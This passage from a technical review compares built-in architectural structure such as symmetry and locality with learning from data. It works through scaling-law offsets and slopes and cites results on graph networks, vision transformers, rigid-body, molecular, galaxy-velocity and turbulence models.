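*Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks* (Luo, Shi and Wu, 2025) extended the comparison mainly to classifying whole graphs, such as molecules. The improved classic networks ranked in the top three on all 14 datasets and came first on eight. The table shows how removing components affected results on three of the datasets, in per cent (average precision for the peptides and accuracy for the others). GatedGCN is a variant that learns how much each neighbour contributes.

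| Dataset and network | Full | No normalisation | No dropout | No edge attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein associations, GCN | 80.8 | 67.1 | 78.9 | 29.9 |
| Peptide functions, GCN | 72.6 | 71.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| CIFAR-10 as graphs, GatedGCN | 77.2 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 72.1 |

On the protein association data, removing the edge attributes hurt performance far more than removing dropout or normalisation. These attributes describe how strongly two proteins are associated, and no regulariser can supply that information. On the peptide data, dropout mattered more than the edge attributes. Low dropout rates were enough on most datasets.

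Normalisation sometimes determined whether a network could learn at all. On an artificial dataset where the task is to assign nodes to clusters, the GCN scored 77.1% with normalisation and 16.6% without it, a drop that looks like a failure of training rather than overfitting.

The 2025 comparison isolates the effect of regularisation less well, because the improved networks also received edge attributes, extra fully connected layers and information about each node's position in the graph. The 2024 comparison changed fewer relational parts and used the same tuning search for the transformers, so it is better evidence that part of the transformers' apparent advantage came from tuning.

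*Rethinking Multi-Label Node Classification* (2026) found a similar pattern when each node can have several labels. Normalisation and residual connections together were central to making classic networks competitive. Dropout consistently improved generalisation, though its effect was sometimes smaller.

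## How the value of built-in structure changes with more data

Most of the networks in the last section were trained on small datasets or artificial tasks. One plausible prediction is that built-in structure will matter less with much larger datasets, because a plain network can learn the same regularities from examples. In Hölzl and colleagues' image experiments, the rotation-equivariant network's lead did shrink as the number of training images grew.

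The other prediction is that built-in structure will keep helping as data grows. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, describe learning as gradually narrowing the set of functions a network might compute. A plain network starts from almost all functions, while one with a built-in symmetry starts from the much smaller set that respects it. The symmetric network may therefore need fewer training steps to find the right function, however much data there is.

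### Offsets and slopes

A scaling law predicts a network's loss from the resources that went into training it. In many experiments, the loss roughly follows a power law,

$$L(x) = \frac{F}{x^{\gamma}}, \qquad \log L = \log F - \gamma \log x,$$

where x is the amount of data or computation. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. F sets its height, or offset, and γ sets how steeply it falls.

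Suppose that a plain network has F = 1 and γ = 0.25, and that three structured networks each start with half its loss but have different slopes.

| Resources | Plain, γ = 0.25 | Structured, γ = 0.25 | Structured, γ = 0.20 | Structured, γ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.079 | 0.032 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.002 |

If the slopes are equal, the structured network always has half the loss, and the plain network needs 16 times the resources to match it. If the structured network has the shallower slope, the plain network overtakes it once resources have grown by a factor of about a million. If it has the steeper slope, its advantage keeps growing. So the prediction that structure will matter less holds only if the structured network has the shallower slope; otherwise, structure keeps helping.

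In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theory of kernel regression, building in a finite symmetry group reduces error only by a constant factor, while building in a continuous group, such as all rotations, also makes error fall faster as data increases. These results may not carry over to ordinary networks.

The slope of a scaling curve is easy to get wrong. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) studies networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, using a dataset of about 11 billion simulated jets. The best learning rate and batch size changed with the training budget, so keeping them fixed can distort the slope. The best way to divide computation between a larger network and more data also has to be found separately for each design. The power law appeared only after a few hundred million jets, so fits to smaller datasets could give the wrong slope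 even when the points seemed to lie on a line.

Many losses also level off at a floor, because some outcomes can't be fully predicted from the inputs. If the floor is 1, a plain network with a loss of 1.010 and a structured one with a loss of 1.005 look almost equal, although the structured network has half as much avoidable loss.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The vision transformer is the best-known case of a network with less built-in structure overtaking one with more. It splits an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. It still uses the same weights for every patch, so it has some of the structure of a convolutional network but much less locality.

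*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) compared vision transformers with convolutional networks. The convolutional networks did better when trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, but the vision transformers overtook them with larger datasets of 14 million and 300 million images. In a separate test on subsets of the largest dataset, a vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed with 9 million images, but better with 90 million. Hybrid networks, which put a transformer on top of convolutional layers, were slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets, but this lead disappeared in larger models.

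Better training recipes soon lowered the amount of data that vision transformers needed. Touvron and colleagues (2020) trained one on ImageNet alone, with stronger augmentation and regularisation, and reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for a network of the same design and image resolution in the original experiments. Training it to imitate a convolutional network's predictions raised accuracy further. Steiner and colleagues (2021) found that well-chosen augmentation and regularisation, together with longer training, could match the benefit of about ten times as much data. The amount of data at which transformers overtook convolutional networks therefore depended on non-relational biases, such as augmentation and regularisation, as well as on the two architectures.

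Convolutional networks also improved. In 2023, Smith and colleagues trained these networks on about 4 billion images. The networks matched vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute, and reached 90.4% on ImageNet after further training. This suggests that locality does not become a handicap with enough data, even though a large dataset made convolution unnecessary for good results.

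### Symmetry and compute in rigid-body prediction

Brehmer and colleagues fitted scaling laws to simulated collisions. Each scene contains 3 to 10 solid objects whose surfaces are made of small triangles, averaging about 5,470 per scene. The network receives the scene at two moments and predicts the position of every triangle's corners at the next. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct answer in the same way.

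They compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which is equivariant under all these transformations. It stores positions, directions and rotations in groups of 16 numbers and combines them only in ways that preserve the symmetry. The ordinary transformer also had plenty of relational structure, because both networks treated each triangle as a token, ignored token order, restricted half of their attention heads to triangles of the same object, and moved every object as a rigid whole. The comparison therefore measures the value of one symmetry, not of relational structure in general.

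**Varying the compute.** In one series of experiments, data were practically unlimited, and the training budget ranged from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. Brehmer and colleagues tried several network sizes at each budget and estimated the best loss for a budget of C operations:

$$L_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{symmetric}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

The symmetric transformer had about half the loss of the plain one at every budget. According to the first formula, the plain transformer needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss.

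The experiment is good evidence that the symmetric network has a better offset than the plain one, but not that their slopes differ. The 95% intervals for the two slopes overlap almost completely (0.213 to 0.284 for the plain network and 0.212 to 0.267 for the symmetric one). The ratio between the losses, calculated from the formulas, falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but given this overlap, the fall is not reliable evidence of a shrinking lead.

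These budgets count nominal operations, which don't correspond directly to time. The count reflects the symmetric transformer's greater use of each weight, at about 61 operations per parameter and token compared with 6 for the plain one, but not how efficiently a graphics processor carries out those operations. The symmetric transformer performs many small operations, which leave much of the processor idle, so two networks with the same nominal budget could differ as much as tenfold in training time. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a 13-fold saving. Brehmer and colleagues expect better software to reduce the problem, but they leave open which network is more efficient in practice.

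The two transformers also use extra compute differently. With ten times the compute, the best plain transformer is about twice as large and trains on five times as many tokens, while the best symmetric one is almost five times as large and trains on twice as many tokens. Brehmer and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the symmetric network can represent free flight and gravity with very few parameters but needs many more to model collisions precisely.

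The other series of experiments fixed the compute budget at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the number of distinct tokens from 2 million to 200 billion, or from roughly 370 examples to 37 million. With the smallest datasets, the networks could see each example hundreds of thousands of times. The symmetric transformer beat the plain one at every dataset size, and its lead was much wider on small datasets.

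Training the plain transformer with data augmentation, which applied new random transformations to the scenes in every epoch, made it as data-efficient as the symmetric transformer when training ran for thousands of epochs. With a single epoch, augmentation made no difference, because each scene appeared in only one orientation either way.

Augmentation could therefore replace built-in symmetry when examples were scarce, but it couldn't remove the symmetric network's lead at equal compute when data were plentiful. This makes sense because a plain network has to use part of its training to learn the symmetry, even with unlimited examples.

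The evidence comes from one task and two architectures. The largest compute budget tested was about a millionth of that used for the largest language models of 2024, so the slopes may not stay equal at that scale.

### Learning molecular structure from data

Some developers of molecular models have stopped building in rotational symmetry. The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024 to predict the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to. Lippmann and Hamprecht quote its developers as finding that the architecture didn't need invariance or equivariance under rotations and shifts. The developers therefore left these properties out to keep the design simple and relied on data augmentation instead.

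AlphaFold 3 is good evidence that a model can be excellent without this symmetry, but it isn't a controlled test of whether the symmetry would have helped. The model also keeps a separate representation for every pair of molecular building blocks, so it still has other relational biases.

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a nearly standard language-model transformer to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. The model received the type and coordinates of every atom and the molecule's overall charge and spin, but no graph of which atoms interact. They trained it on 4 million molecular structures from Open Molecules 2025, a collection of quantum-mechanical calculations.

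Graph networks for molecules usually connect only atoms within a fixed distance, which engineers usually set between about 6 and 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The transformer learned a similar kind of locality by itself. In its early layers, average attention fell roughly with the inverse square of the distance between atoms, as electrostatic forces do, and dropped off at around the same range.

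Kreiman and colleagues measured the distance within which 90% of each atom's attention fell. In later layers, this distance was short for tightly packed atoms and longer for isolated ones, for which distant atoms matter relatively more. A fixed cutoff can't adapt in this way. Some attention heads put almost all their weight on the nearest atom, and one gave more weight to atoms further away.

Kreiman and colleagues tested how this structure depends on data by using artificial energies. They made the energy between two atoms fall as $1/r^{\alpha}$, with α equal to 1, 2 or 4, and estimated the corresponding exponent from the trained network's attention. With small networks and little data, the estimates for the three cases were in the right order but inaccurate. With more data and larger networks, they moved closer to the true values.

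The next experiment compared a billion-parameter transformer with eSEN, a rotation-equivariant graph network with 6 million parameters. Both had the same training data and similar compute budgets of around $10^{20}$ operations. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

| Measure | Graph network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error (meV) | 129.8 | 118.0 |
| Force error (meV per ångström) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
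| Time to process 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 26.3 | 17.2 |
| Training speed (atoms per second) | 32,000 | 42,000 |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower, but its force error was 41% higher. Forces matter because simulations use them to move the atoms. In short simulations of ten molecules, however, the transformer matched the distances between atoms given by a larger model, trained on more data, more closely than two versions of the graph network did.

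The transformer was faster despite having over 160 times as many parameters. Graph networks use each parameter many times and involve irregular operations that run slowly on current hardware. The plain transformer also made better use of the hardware in Brehmer and colleagues' experiments.

Kreiman and colleagues helped the transformer learn the symmetry by randomly rotating the training molecules. When they rotated a test molecule, the predicted forces turned with it almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 would be exact). Conservation of energy was harder to achieve, because simulations gained or lost energy when the transformer predicted forces directly. The researchers had to train it further to derive its forces from the energy.

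Kreiman and colleagues showed that a plain transformer can learn much of the structure engineers used to build in, provided it has millions of examples and some data augmentation. They fitted scaling laws to the transformer, which was still improving at a billion parameters. However, they compared it with eSEN at only one budget, so it is unclear from their results which model would improve faster with more resources.

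Results like these fit Rich Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that methods with built-in human knowledge help at first, but general methods that use growing computing power work better in the long run. However, Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that even attention has an exact built-in symmetry under reordering of the tokens. Hardly anyone tries to learn this symmetry from data, perhaps because there are so many orderings.

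For rotations, Lippmann and Hamprecht describe the evidence as conflicting. Some researchers suggest that exact symmetry makes models scale worse. Others have tested networks that describe each atom's surroundings in a coordinate frame built from its neighbours, which makes them exactly equivariant. These improved faster with more data than networks trained with data augmentation, although the augmented networks were sometimes more accurate on small datasets. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that structure helps most when data are scarce.

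### Galaxy velocities

Cosmologists can map where galaxies are, but can't directly measure how they move under the gravity of their surroundings. Tröster, Mirkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Velocityformer*, trained networks to infer these velocities from the galaxies' positions. More accurate velocities make it easier to detect the gas around galaxies.

The physics has full rotational symmetry, but the observations don't. Astronomers work out a galaxy's distance from how far the expansion of the universe has shifted its light towards red. The galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also shifts the light, so the galaxy appears slightly too near or too far. This makes the line of sight a special direction. Velocityformer, an equivariant graph network with attention, therefore treats each galaxy's position along the line of sight as a number that rotation doesn't change.

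The table gives the correlation between true and predicted line-of-sight velocities after training on 4 or 38 simulations of the universe. All the networks also received the standard physical estimate as an input.

| Method | 4 simulations | 38 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard physical estimate alone | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Convolutional network (U-Net) | 0.708 | 0.734 |
| Graph network without rotational symmetry | 0.718 | 0.738 |
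| Plain transformer | 0.721 | 0.753 |
| Velocityformer with full rotational symmetry | 0.728 | 0.765 |
| Velocityformer with the line of sight marked | 0.741 | 0.779 |

In a larger experiment with about 10 million training samples from 3,800 simulations, Velocityformer reached any given loss with 10 to 100 times less data than the other networks, and it still had the lowest loss at the end. Its loss also seemed to fall more steeply, but the fitted slope depended so much on the fitting range that Tröster and colleagues did not report a value.

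A large reduction in the data needed can correspond to a small difference in accuracy. With 4 simulations, Velocityformer's correlation was only 0.02 higher than the plain transformer's, and the plain transformer with 38 simulations did better than Velocityformer with 4. The structure may not help much when researchers can run thousands of simulations that need little computation. It is more useful for the most realistic simulations, which need so much computation that only a few exist.

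Assuming too much symmetry did some harm, but more data partly made up for it. When both versions were trained on 4 simulations, the fully symmetric one had a mean squared error 0.025 higher than the one with the line of sight marked. With 38 simulations, the difference fell to 0.004, but the gap in correlation stayed about the same.

Other kinds of built-in structure were less useful. Velocityformer connects each galaxy only to its ten nearest neighbours to save computation, although gravity acts over any distance. Adding connections improved the results but soon became impractical. Tröster and colleagues also tried the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which had done well on rigid bodies, but it trained unstably and didn't beat the simpler networks. Velocityformer takes much longer per sample than a plain transformer, which they attribute mostly to less mature software.

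### Jets and turbulence

The jet study found two clear examples of a better offset, though neither involves built-in symmetry. In one, giving the networks more detailed measurements of each jet's particles lowered the loss at every compute budget and hardly changed the slope. The exception was a network with only the most basic measurements, which was already close to the lowest loss it could reach.

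Extra training tasks also lowered the loss on the main task at equal compute. One was to decide whether the two particle tracks in each possible pair started at the same point. This teaches the network about relations through its training labels instead of its architecture. In a network of fixed size, the extra tasks increased the training time from 73 to 101 microseconds per jet, which cancelled part of the gain. The extra labels contain information that the main task doesn't provide, so the result doesn't show that a relational architecture would have the same lasting benefit.

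The value of symmetry in models of turbulence depends on which resource is scarce. Computer simulations of large flows can't resolve the smallest eddies, so they need an estimate of the stress those eddies exert on the rest of the flow. In *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to make this estimate for flow through a channel. Some were equivariant under the 24 rotations of a cube, the ones that preserve the simulation's grid. The others were plain networks trained on rotated copies of the data.

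A symmetric network with 46,872 parameters beat a plain one with 95,429 in all six tests, which included new parts of the channel and a faster, more turbulent flow. Its predictions' correlation with the true stress was 0.04 to 0.07 higher. It also needed less data, and its loss fell more steeply as the training set grew. But the full training set contained only 900 small blocks of fluid, so the experiment can't show whether this continues with abundant data.

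The plain networks overtook the symmetric ones above about 600,000 parameters. They also had a lower loss at equal running time, because the symmetric networks were slower. McConkey and colleagues argue that small networks are the relevant case, since a flow simulation has to run the network at every grid point. But running time matters for the same reason, and the plain networks did better on that measure.

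The benefit of built-in symmetry also depended on the network's input. McConkey and colleagues trained other networks that used the flow at a single point, and these performed almost equally poorly with and without symmetry. Their correlation near the channel wall was about 0.52, barely better than the 0.49 of a formula from 1979. The convolutional networks, which also used neighbouring points, reached 0.70 without symmetry and 0.76 with it, so access to neighbouring points mattered more than symmetry. McConkey and colleagues trained each network only once, so small differences may be due to chance.
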